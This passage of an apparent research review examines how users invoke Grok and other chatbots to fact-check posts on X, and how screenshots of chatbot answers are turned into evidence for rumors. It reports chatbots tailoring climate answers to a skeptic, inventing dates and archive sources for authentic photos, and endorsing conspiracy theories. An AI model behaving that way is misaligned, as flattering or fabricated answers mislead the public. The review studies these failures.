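Bobek and colleagues randomly sampled Grok's replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025, and matched each reply to the post that prompted it, which gave them 169,137 pairs. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose, and two research assistants labeled 500 pairs as a check. Of the prompts, 79.8 percent were replies in an existing thread, so people mostly turned to Grok in reaction to something they had just read. The largest group, 36.6 percent, asked for general information, while 17.8 percent asked Grok to verify a claim, 12.5 percent were part of a debate, and 9.9 percent were jokes.

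In this sample, 76.8 percent of users asked Grok only once. That probably exaggerates how casual the use was, because the sample contains only a small part of Grok's replies. Someone who asked it twenty times that spring could easily appear in the data once.

In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025, each of which could fall into several categories. Fact-checking was involved in 21.7 percent of them. In 18.9 percent, users wanted support for their side of an argument, and in 13.5 percent they argued with Grok itself. Fact-checking and arguing were both more common deep in a thread, while people who tagged Grok in the opening post more often wanted advice or something creative.

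Users can ask a chatbot to support their view indirectly. One user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together," then asked why it was relevant to the people mentioned in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Neither question contains a false claim, but together they lead Grok toward saying that those people resembled Epstein. Another user repeatedly asked for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of Covid-19, ten at a time, and made a public show of the growing list. Some people quoted something Grok had written earlier instead of asking a question.

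Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy from Grok in these threads. When users pushed back, Grok frequently replied that it stood by the facts and explained them again. In the Global Witness test, however, Grok adjusted its climate answers to suit an invented skeptic. One possible reason is that a one-line question under somebody else's post reveals far less about the user than the skeptic's introduction did.

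### How many people see the reply

In spring 2025, Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to answer when users tagged it. But they tagged it a median of 5.18 hours after the thread began, when many readers had already moved on. As a result, the median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample got 44 impressions and no likes, replies or reposts. Mei and colleagues checked the replies in their sample after 48 hours and found a median of 20 views, compared with 39,304 for the posts that opened the threads.

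Most of Grok's replies get almost no attention, but a few get a great deal, so the replies as a whole can have many readers even though the median is low. Mei and colleagues found an average of 147 views, about seven times their median. Suppose that 99 replies out of 100 got 20 views each and the last one got 12,720. The median would be 20 and the average 147, as in the study, but a single reply would account for almost 87 percent of all the views. The real distribution is less extreme but has the same general shape.

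Grok posted about 13,000 replies an hour during that study, or some 314,000 a day. At an average of 147 views per reply, that comes to about 46 million views a day. A person who reads ten replies counts as ten views.

The most widely viewed answers matter more to the spread of rumors than the typical answer does. A false answer that 20 people read will usually do little damage, while one under a viral video can reach thousands in an hour. View counts also miss copies. If someone screenshots a reply with 20 views and posts it in a Telegram channel, X does not count the people who see it there.

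### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

For *@Grok Is This True?*, the largest study of fact-checking by chatbots on X, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-check request that users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests in their February 2026 version. In the latest version, version 5 from September 2026, the count is 1,555,275, according to a separate study by Wack and Warren (2026), *Fact-check?*.

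For version 5, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 percent of the time, a gap of 1.4 points. In the February version, which used 100 posts, the gap was wider, at 54.5 percent against 64.0. The researchers concluded from that smaller sample that Grok agreed with professionals significantly less often than they agreed among themselves.

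The 57.9 percent figure measures agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't mean that Grok misleads people two times in five. There were three possible ratings, and "uncertain" against "false" counts as a disagreement just as much as "true" against "false". The professionals disagreed about as often, so many of the posts were evidently hard to rate. The similar percentages don't show that Grok is as good as a fact-checker, because two raters can match a third equally often even if one makes harmless errors and the other occasionally invents a source.

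Renault and colleagues' other results come from the February version. Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on only 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated. On 13.6 percent, one called the post true and the other called it false. A person who dislikes one bot's verdict therefore has about a one in seven chance of getting the opposite from the other. Versions of Grok that software developers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. The way xAI set up the bot, perhaps for speed or brevity, may have made its answers worse than the underlying model could produce.

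Users who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both groups were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. So Republicans were using an assistant that often contradicted people on their own side, which suggests they weren't using it only to hear what they wanted. The data don't show whether they accepted the answers.

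The researchers ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans to find out whether such answers change minds. Reading an AI fact check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks did in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the fact check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

X always shows Grok's name, so the version of the experiment that identified Grok is closer to real use. Its result is also what research on rumor would predict, since the effect of a denial depends on who makes it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found something similar when 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants had been given reason to think it was politically biased.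 In both experiments, people who distrusted the source seem to have discounted a correction that might otherwise have worked.

### Why Community Notes cannot confirm a post

X also checks posts through Community Notes, which relies on volunteers. Contributors need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, a representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. A note appears under a post only if people who have usually disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful.

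The algorithm behind this rule uses a technique called matrix factorization. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that a person u will give to a note n:

rating = μ + b(u) + b(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating and b(u) is how generously the person tends to rate. The two f terms place the person and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, b(n), is the note's appeal to people regardless of viewpoint, and it determines whether the note qualifies for display.

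Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and two equally generous raters are at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale. If both rate a note as helpful (1), the algorithm sets b(n) at 0.5 and places the note in the middle of the scale. If the rater at +1 gives it 1 and the rater at −1 gives it 0, the difference in viewpoint explains both ratings, so b(n) is 0 and the note stays hidden, even if a thousand more raters at +1 find it helpful.

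A second rule excludes notes that confirm a post, however popular they are. Each note's author must classify the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading." Wack and Warren found in the system's public code that the two rules that promote notes to display skip those marked "not misleading," while the rules that reject notes apply to both kinds.

X stopped assigning any status to confirming notes in March 2022, saying that raters often marked them as unnecessary. It resumed later that year but has not let them qualify for display since, though it says it plans to. The original explanation looks weak because, in the 2022 data, raters gave "not needed" as a reason in 11.2 percent of their negative ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4 percent for notes that called a post misleading. A better argument for caution is that a visible confirmation could lend credibility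 to a post that is accurate but misleading in context, as with the two Indian states.

The exclusion matters because many doubted posts are accurate. Wack and Warren took a 10 percent random sample of replies from January and February 2026 in which users tagged Grok with a phrase such as "is this true," which gave them 47,899 queries. Their main results cover the 36,675 queries about posts that opened a thread and were still online, a total of 29,294 posts. Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these posts and called 51.4 percent of them true. By subject area, that share ranged from 49.4 percent for religion to 58.3 percent for science and climate.

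This figure depends on Grok being right, which people dispute. To check Grok's verdicts, the researchers had a Perplexity model rate about 600 of the posts without access to Grok's answers. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. If Perplexity's verdicts are correct, about one in five of Grok's "false" verdicts rejected an accurate post. For someone who already doubts official information, that error can do as much harm as calling a false post true. The real error rate could be higher, because two models that search the same web may make the same mistakes.

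### Speed and coverage

By early 2026, Grok's median response time in Wack and Warren's data had fallen to 59 seconds. When X displayed a note on a post, it appeared a median of 7.3 hours after a user first asked Grok about the post. Volunteers wrote notes on 15.6 percent of the posts, and X displayed one on 3.3 percent, or 968 posts. Grok answered about thirty queries for every post with a displayed note.

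Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample. Raters marked these notes "Helpful" in 60.6 percent of ratings, compared with 50.0 percent for critical notes, but none of the confirming notes appeared under a post. Accurate posts occasionally got a critical note. Where Grok had judged such a post true, volunteers had written in 57.3 percent of the displayed notes that its central claim was false. Readers of those threads would see X's two checking systems contradict each other.

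Notes have a large advantage over Grok's replies because X shows them directly under the post, while a reply may sit dozens of comments down. Since September 2025, however, AI accounts have been writing notes too. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, estimated that their share of displayed notes rose from 11 percent in December to about 18 percent in early January 2026. Human raters have to approve AI-written notes, but a false one about the "No Kings" protests still spread as a screenshot, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

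Grok may also be drawing people away from the volunteer-run Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used three months of data from before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. The actual numbers of requests, notes, ratings and contributors all fell below the projection. A projection from three months of data can't rule out other causes, and Indicator points out that participation was declining anyway. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note, after accounting for other differences. Both findings could be true, because people may lose interest in writing notes overall without avoiding the posts where Grok has answered.

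### A fast aid or an unreliable authority

Grok is useful for checking claims. It answers within a minute, in many languages, and it can tell a doubtful reader that a post is true, which Community Notes cannot do. Mantzarlis (2026) observes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that it still relies on mainstream sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. Its answers can also improve after fact-checkers publish their work. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them. Grok later used one of the articles to say correctly that some images of Earth were not real.

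*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) presents evidence that users who correct misinformation can avoid hostility by calling on Grok instead of confronting someone directly. This could encourage more people to challenge a rumor, including people inside a group that punishes dissent, although the hostility may shift to Grok.

One argument against relying on Grok is that readers often cannot check its answers. Only 30.4 percent of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or linked to one. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no support. An early version of Renault and colleagues' paper, which Glauser (2026) cites in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, found that chatbots also rated as true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that Community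 Notes marked as misleading.

Grok's reliability in public threads depends largely on the question. Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI is useful against well-debunked conspiracy theories and often repeated myths but struggles with breaking news. Many of the worst errors in the Kirk case and the wars in the Middle East involved new events or pictures. In Wack and Warren's sample, nearly 90 percent of the answered queries concerned a factual claim, and 5 percent asked whether an image or video was authentic. Grok could therefore be reasonably helpful in most threads and still fail in the ones where a rumor is growing fastest. For a well-documented claim, it is a decent first step if the reader opens the sources. In the first hours of a crisis, its answer adds little to what the crowd already believes, and people may mistake it for independent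 confirmation.

All these numbers describe X as a whole, which is not a low-trust community. About half of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in languages other than English, and entertainment came up almost as often as politics. Both Republicans and Democrats ask for fact checks, and most do so under posts by strangers, in threads where anyone can object. Distrustful groups exist on X, but no study has separately measured how often they tag Grok or whether they believe its answers.

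The closest evidence is a pattern that Mei and colleagues noticed while reading threads. When Grok rejected a conspiracy theory, some users attacked it as a tool of the left or the mainstream media, and others accused X of censoring Grok. Still others praised Grok for defending the truth in this kind of exchange, so some threads may have contained both attacks and praise.

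## How distrustful communities turn an answer into evidence

People who dislike what Grok writes in a public thread can dispute it there, next to the question that produced it. Someone who asks a chatbot in private has far more control over what others see. They can choose the question, keep an answer that helps their case, post a screenshot of it without the prompt or caveats, and add a caption that shapes how readers interpret it. The neighbor in the invented water rumor did all of this in a few minutes, perhaps without thinking of it as editing.

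NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the company's monitoring has found people with an agenda citing replies they got from chatbots by using leading prompts. It doesn't report how often this happens, and most of the evidence consists of incidents that journalists noticed.

### QAnon and the general's denial

QAnon is a conspiracy theory that Donald Trump is secretly fighting a cabal of Satanic, child-eating Democrats. Its followers take their clues from an anonymous poster called Q. Many of them admired Michael Flynn, a retired general and Trump's former national security adviser, but Flynn said QAnon was "total nonsense" in a private phone call in 2021, and believers struggled to explain why.

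In 2024, a member of The Great Awakening, a pro-QAnon message board, asked ChatGPT how Flynn's denouncement of Q "could play into asymmetric psychological warfare." In the reply, quoted in Thalen's *QAnon believers blown away by ChatGPT 'proof' conspiracy is real*, ChatGPT suggested that distancing himself gave Flynn "plausible deniability" and let him keep guiding "digital soldiers" without legal trouble, and it added seven more points. One member was "dumbfounded that a computer generated an explanation like this" and liked that it contained no mainstream media talking points. Others wrote that they were no longer angry with Flynn.

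The wording of the question explains much of the answer. In the audit by FitzGerald and colleagues, leading questions did not make the answers worse, perhaps because a question such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" gives the chatbot a false statement to correct. The question about Flynn contained no false statement, because he had denounced Q and the question asked only how a denial could serve a secret strategy. ChatGPT could list possibilities without claiming that any had happened, but the board's members treated the list as an explanation of what Flynn had done.

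That explanation also made Flynn's denial useless as evidence of his real views, since it implied he would denounce Q whether he secretly supported it or sincerely opposed it. Believers could then keep trusting both Flynn and the theory.

Members could see the prompt, since another member put the same question to Grok. Grok's reply treated QAnon as a source of misinformation, and the board disliked it. One commenter called ChatGPT's answers "way more based," slang for admirably frank, and complained that Grok treated Q as a disinformation campaign against the people. Members could compare the two replies, and those Thalen quotes preferred the one that fitted their views. He quotes only a few people from one thread, so we can't tell what the silent readers thought. The companies have since replaced the 2024 models, and a current one might answer differently.

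### The National Guard photographs

In June 2025, Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. On June 9, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of soldiers asleep on a crowded floor and blamed Trump for the conditions. The San Francisco Chronicle had published the pictures that day.

One of the earliest replies to the photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops asked why the images were so grainy and included a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer. The answer gave the picture a title and placed the scene at Kabul airport during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. According to ChatGPT, the picture was taken on August 19, 2021, and first appeared three days later in DVIDS, a military image library. Tuquero (2025) reports in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* that Grok also linked the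 photos to Afghanistan.

The dates and the title made the answer look like the result of a search, but they also made it easy to check. The fact-checking site Lead Stories went through the 78 DVIDS pictures labeled "Afghanistan Evacuation" that had the right publication date, and found neither photograph among them (*Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan in 2021*, 2025). The Pentagon later confirmed that the photographs were authentic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fake videos, photos turn Los Angeles protests into hotbed of misinformation*.

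Newsom's critics used the false date in different ways. Some accused him of passing off old pictures as new, and one man made a video arguing that the pictures showed how President Biden had treated the troops. Laura Loomer, a conservative commentator, wrote that Newsom had used "an AI photo." The pictures could not be both four years old and AI-generated, but either claim supported the idea that Newsom was lying. The rumors about Arizona's elections changed similarly, with new accusations against the same villains.

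Dirks, writing for NewsGuard, traced the Afghanistan claim to a post showing a ChatGPT answer, which got 214,300 views and 170 likes in two days. Loomer's post, which cited no chatbot, got 341,000 views and 9,500 likes. The ChatGPT post therefore got about one like for every 1,260 views, compared with one for every 36 views of Loomer's. Loomer has a large audience that tends to agree with her, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a widely viewed AI screenshot necessarily persuades people.

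The user who posted the screenshot later ran a reverse image search, found the Chronicle's pictures and wrote that they were clearly not from Afghanistan. She seems to have been sincerely puzzled. Loomer's post stayed up. The case shows how people can use a chatbot's answer as evidence, but most of those who spread these claims were partisans on an open platform, so it offers little insight into low-trust communities in particular.

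### What a screenshot leaves out

The person who shares a screenshot controls what it shows. According to *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026), people use screenshots to carry a post to another platform, keep it in case the author deletes it, combine it with others, mark the words that matter, or discuss it without giving its author more views. Sharers can also mislead people by cropping out context or inventing the whole post. In one of the paper's examples, somebody fabricated a tweet in which a Florida doctor appeared to say that she would not regret a Covid-19 vaccine even if it killed her, and she faced harassment as a result.

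The researchers argue from examples and did not count how often any of this happens. They also studied pictures of social media posts, which usually have a public original, but a private conversation with a chatbot has none unless the user shares it. Repeating the question is a poor way to check a screenshot, because a genuine one may show an answer that the chatbot will never give again. Even a journalist who suspects a fake may be unable to prove it, and Thalen cautiously writes that ChatGPT "allegedly" gave its reply about Flynn.

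A screenshot can also outlast a company's correction. After Charlie Kirk's murder, pro-Kremlin sources claimed that he had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies called Myrotvorets. As proof, they cited an AI-generated Google summary stating that he had been on the list since 2024. NewsGuard searched the database and did not find him. Google replied that the summary broke its policies and that it was taking action, but the company could not remove copies people had already saved.

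### A chatbot that needs no leading question

In June 2026, conservative influencers were posting answers from Uncensored AI, a chatbot that its makers advertise as free of censorship. Thomas and Schumann, reporting on a NewsGuard investigation, describe screenshots from three of them. Sulaiman Ahmed asked the chatbot who it thought had killed Kirk, and the answer was "Israeli intelligence or their proxies." Mike Engleman posted an answer that accused the Democratic Party of rigging the 2020 election. Matt Wallace said the chatbot had found "ties to a government program" in two attempts on Trump's life. No evidence supports any of these claims.

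Ahmed's question was neutral. He did not need to put a conspiracy theory into the prompt because he had chosen a chatbot that readily endorses them. The chatbot also supplied the interpretation, writing that the murder "reeks of a professional hit," so he had little to add in a caption.

When Thomas and Schumann tried this chatbot, most of its answers were conspiracy theories, often with insults for anyone who disagreed, but it sometimes gave a more thoughtful reply to the same question. The influencers may have received such replies too and not posted them, but only they would know.

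Thomas and Schumann give no view counts for the Uncensored AI screenshots, so the number of people who saw them is unknown. The three influencers have 3.4 million followers combined, but that total counts anyone who follows all three of them three times, many followers never see a given post, and reposts reach people who follow none of them. Loomer had 1.7 million followers when her post about Newsom got 341,000 views, a fifth of that number.

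### Why a distrusted machine can persuade

Members of a low-trust community may take a chatbot's answer seriously, even though it comes from a large technology company, partly because a machine seems to have no stake in the argument. *FAccT-Checked*, a 2026 review of AI in journalism, discusses the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people treat a machine's output as objective because a machine produced it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which people saw algorithms' decisions as less driven by self-interest or bad intentions than human ones. It adds that a chatbot's encyclopedic tone and lack of a visible race, gender or class strengthen this impression.

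People who use chatbots also sometimes describe them as impartial. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who consider asking AI about health and relationships, several respondents considered chatbots inherently unbiased. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) quotes a participant who found the AI's guidance "free from bias," even though the study was about sycophancy. The researchers counted only volunteered remarks, so they could not estimate how common this opinion was. None of this work sampled communities that distrust institutions. It shows that many people regard machines as impartial, but we can only guess whether distrustful people do too.

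Some activists clearly expect the appeal to AI to work. In March 2025, a paper that rejected human-caused global warming listed Grok 3 as its lead author, and a blog post promoting it got more than a million views, according to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*. The paper's human co-authors included Willie Soon, a longtime opponent of mainstream climate science, and Grok's analysis relied partly on his disputed papers. In the AFP report *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, which the Bangkok Post carried, microbiologist Elisabeth Bik noted that the paper included its data but no prompts. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher, objected that anybody could claim, "I didn't write this, the AI did, so this is unbiased."

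A chatbot can also persuade people who think it is biased against them. If they believe its makers ordered it to protect the official story, an answer that supports the rumor looks like an admission. People usually find witnesses more believable when their testimony hurts their own side. This second explanation is an inference from how people judge human witnesses, and the studies above do not test it. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how strong the effect could be.

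Suppose a reader thinks a rumor has a 10 percent chance of being true. She believes the bot would affirm it 30 percent of the time if it were true, because its makers usually suppress the truth, and only 1 percent of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 rumors like this one, 100 would be true and the bot would affirm 30 of them. It would also affirm 9 of the 900 false ones. That makes 39 affirmed rumors, of which 30 are true:

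(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

One screenshot has raised her estimate that the rumor is true from 10 percent to 77. But whoever posted it may have used a leading prompt, which would make the bot affirm the rumor 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent if it were false. Out of 1,000 rumors, 100 of them true, the bot would then affirm 90 true ones and 720 false ones. Her estimate should then rise only to 90 out of 810, or 11 percent, even though the screenshot would look exactly the same.

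The table adds a reader who considers the bot impartial. All its numbers are invented for illustration, and every row starts from a 10 percent chance that the rumor is true.

| How the bot behaves | Affirms a true rumor | Affirms a false rumor | Chance it is true if the bot affirms it | Chance it is true if the bot does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its makers suppress the truth | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |
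| It is impartial and usually right | 90% | 3% | 77% | 1% |
| Someone used a leading prompt | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |

A suspicious reader and a trusting one can therefore react to a supportive answer in the same way, because the reaction depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 30 to 1 for both. They react differently when the bot rejects the rumor, because the suspicious reader expected a denial anyway, and their belief in the rumor drops only from 10 percent to 7.

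She calculates correctly from mistaken assumptions. An official who admits to a cover-up may know something the public does not, but a chatbot has usually only read what others wrote about the rumor. Chatbots also affirm false claims more often than she thinks. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that 35 percent of responses on news topics in NewsGuard's 2025 audit contained false information. The rate may be much lower for current models and ordinary questions, but if 35 percent replaced the 3 percent in the second row, the trusting reader's 77 percent would fall to 22 percent.

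### The answers nobody posts

A supportive answer can be rare and still be easy to get. The calculation is the same as for Grok's replies about the fake airport video. If only 5 percent of a chatbot's answers support a certain rumor, the chance that 20 independent tries produce at least one such answer is 64 percent:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In this illustration, the 20 tries could come from one stubborn believer or from 20 group members who each ask once. In the second case, nobody has to be dishonest. Nineteen people get a dull answer and see no reason to post it, while the twentieth gets a surprising one and posts it.

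Selection also weakens the apparent admission. If the suspicious reader knows that 20 people asked and that the group would post any supportive answer, she should consider how likely they were to get at least one. At her own rates of 30 and 1 percent, this is nearly certain if the rumor is true and about 18 percent likely if it is false. Her belief should then rise to 38 percent, about half of what the screenshot alone seemed to justify. In practice, she rarely knows how many people asked.

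Real attempts are not independent. A model that firmly rejects a rumor may reject it 20 times in a row, while a user who learns from each failure may need only three attempts. There is some evidence that people do try again. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) examined records of conversations with 15 models and found that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered nearly identical prompts. For one model, refusals appeared to make users more likely to continue, which he traced to persistent users who retried the request. His data concern refusals in general. No one has measured how often members of distrustful groups repeat a question about a rumor or how many answers they discard.

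### Unwelcome answers and refusals

The Great Awakening board's reaction to Grok and the complaints about Grok on X are reported incidents, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions measured how much people discount a chatbot that seems biased. Among participants who received no warning about bias, a conversation with ChatGPT lowered agreement with a misconception by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that the chatbot's training data favored the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less.

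Those participants wrote more than the others and argued with the chatbot more, but most of the effect remained. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) is also encouraging, since correct AI fact checks increased trust in true headlines and reduced it in false ones among both liberals and conservatives. But in a distrustful community, other members may reward someone for rejecting the chatbot's answer, and neither experiment reproduced that.

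When a chatbot declines to answer, some people conclude that it is hiding something. Gab and Uncensored AI market themselves as an escape from this supposed censorship. The suspicion is hard to disprove, because a refusal meant to prevent harm can look the same as one meant to protect a government. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that even researchers lack systematic methods for telling the two apart.

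In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated answers to general questions. Some answers were correct, others were fabricated, and most participants also saw refusals. Participants were least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognized that the fabrications were less accurate than the correct answers. When a system sometimes refused, people did not consider its other answers more accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

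The researchers left out political questions and did not ask whether anyone suspected censorship. Their experiment therefore shows only that people dislike refusals, and the claim that people interpret them as censorship rests on reports. The wording of a refusal could matter, since Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Let Them Down Easy!* that giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

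Chatbots now decline fewer questions about the news, so they give more false answers that people can post as proof of a rumor. People also have fewer refusals to post as proof of censorship.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People who distrust the official version of an event can also use AI as a reason to reject what they see. After Kirk's murder, conspiracy-minded accounts claimed that video of the shooting was AI-generated and that the event was staged. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that he and his colleagues had analyzed several of the videos and found no sign of manipulation. As convincing fakes become common, it gets easier to pass off real evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend."

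A chatbot can supply the apparent expertise. On September 2, 2025, Trump posted a video of a US strike on a boat in the Caribbean. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, asked Google's Gemini about it and posted the reply that the video was "highly likely" to be AI-generated, citing cartoonish explosions and unnatural water. Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* reproduces the minister's list of reasons, which ends with an appeal to US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop encouraging war, presumably the minister's own addition.

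Gemini's reply included a caveat that it could not confirm which tools had made the video, but Ñáñez presented the matter as "proven." The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported that relatives and neighbors of the victims soon told a Venezuelan news outlet that 11 men had died when the strike destroyed their speedboat. Their accounts don't authenticate the video, but they contradict the suggestion that Washington had invented the strike. The technique is not confined to people who distrust governments, since a government posted this answer.

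Chatbots also lead people to dismiss real pictures as old. Some of Grok's errors about Gaza and Minab had this effect. The German broadcaster DW reports that when Grok placed another set of Gaza images in Yemen, users flooded a post with the claim. In October 2025, Grok told users that an aerial shot of a protest shown on the news channel MSNBC came from 2017, and politicians including Senator Ted Cruz accused the channel of lying. That's Nonsense, a small fact-checking site, found that the footage was new and that the "community note" Grok cited was a proposal X had not approved. Cruz later deleted his post.

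These are individual cases, and the available numbers don't show how common the pattern is. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group with a team that examines suspected deepfakes, says a third of the cases it receives involve people denying that a real event happened or claiming that nobody can know. People send the team the disputes they find hard, so its cases aren't a representative sample of what circulates online.

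*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined how commenters judged an AI-generated recording that supposedly caught Sudan's army chief ordering an attack on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned AI. Commenters mainly objected to the politics of the claim or to the Israeli presenter who had posted it. They were right to distrust this recording, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a real one.

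The other study, *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026), examined a Reddit forum where members judge whether pictures and videos are AI-generated. On 285 items with a known answer, the forum was right 72 percent of the time. It mistook 55 of 166 real items for AI and 24 of 119 AI items for real. The odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16 percent a month during the study.

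The people who submitted these items knew the answers and wanted to test the others, so the items may have been unusually hard. The members also share an interest in spotting AI, not a distrust of institutions. A group that wanted a picture to be fake might do worse. Most members relied on how an image looked. They tried to trace an item to its source in only about 4 percent of the comments that gave reasons, though that is how fact-checkers settled the dispute over the National Guard photographs.

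## How answers change and spread across alternative platforms

When members of a group accept a chatbot's answer as evidence, some repeat it. They may copy it exactly, by reposting a screenshot or forwarding a message, or they may reword it and change its meaning. Some also post it on an alternative platform, a social media service such as Gab or Truth Social that attracts people who reject mainstream platforms or their moderation. Most research on retelling and spread concerns ordinary rumors, news stories and memes, not chatbot answers.

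### What people drop and what they keep

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant retells what the previous one said. William Stern ran the first in 1902, and Allport and Postman's, published in 1947, became the best known. In their experiments, one person described a picture from memory to a second, who had not seen it. The second described it to a third, and so on, while the researchers recorded every version.

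When Allport and Postman had people pass descriptions of pictures down a chain, about 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. They called this shortening "leveling." People kept reporting a few selected details, which stood out more as the rest vanished, and the psychologists called this "sharpening." They used "assimilation" for changes that made an account more coherent and closer to what the tellers already believed or cared about. For example, one picture showed a white man holding a razor. According to *Spreading Rumors*, a Macmillan textbook caption, people later in the chain eventually remembered him as Black, which matched a racial stereotype.

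Other researchers repeated these experiments with similar results, but critics doubted that real rumors spread the same way. A participant in a chain hears the story once, from one person, and has no reason to care about it. Shibutani's entry *Rumor* describes a field experiment in a girls' school, where the principal removed four students from class and researchers planted a rumor linking the four to missing examinations. The girls cared about the matter, and the researchers found no distortion as the story spread.

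Real rumors can also grow. After the murder of a 15-year-old girl, people suspected a man she had babysat for. They added reports about his absence from a party that night, his relationship with his wife, and other things the police were supposedly hiding. Shibutani reconciles this with the chain experiments by suggesting that each item may get shorter while people keep adding new ones. Both can happen to a rumor in an online thread, because readers of the thread can scroll up to the original post, while people who read a summary on another platform usually can't see it.

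A more recent experiment, reported in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), measured both the loss of detail and the effect on listeners in 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain received information from media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and talked about it freely with the second. Each later participant heard about it only from the one before. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen came up again in the second conversation, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which reached the end.

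The messages in different chains grew less alike with each step. On average, 53 percent of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the first step, and 87 percent was missing by the tenth. The messages lost facts faster than they lost their alarming tone, because reassuring statements disappeared faster than negative ones. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring statements and emphasize the harms, while those who were less worried tended to do the reverse. The link was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.25), and the researchers measured these opinions after the conversations, so part of the link may reflect the influence of what people had just said on their opinions.

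Listeners moved toward the message they received. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

new concern = old concern + s × (message − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 to 1, "message" is the share of negative statements among those that took a side, and s is how strongly people respond, which the researchers estimated at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative would end up at 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58, and would then probably pass on a slightly more alarming message than before.

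When the researchers simulated a chain of people who all began with the highest concern, a perfectly balanced message quickly came to match the group's view. A low-trust community might do the same to a balanced chatbot answer. However, the simulation assumes that people slant messages toward their opinions, so it can only show where that habit leads. The actual participants were not a distrustful group and had nothing to gain from pleasing one another.

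Fear does not always make people amplify a risk when they pass on information about it. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) had 146 people read articles on triclosan and then inform someone else about it. The researchers had put some of them under stress beforehand, and these people became less concerned than the others. This seems to conflict with Shibutani's view that people under intense excitement stop being critical, but a stressful laboratory task may have little in common with a disaster.

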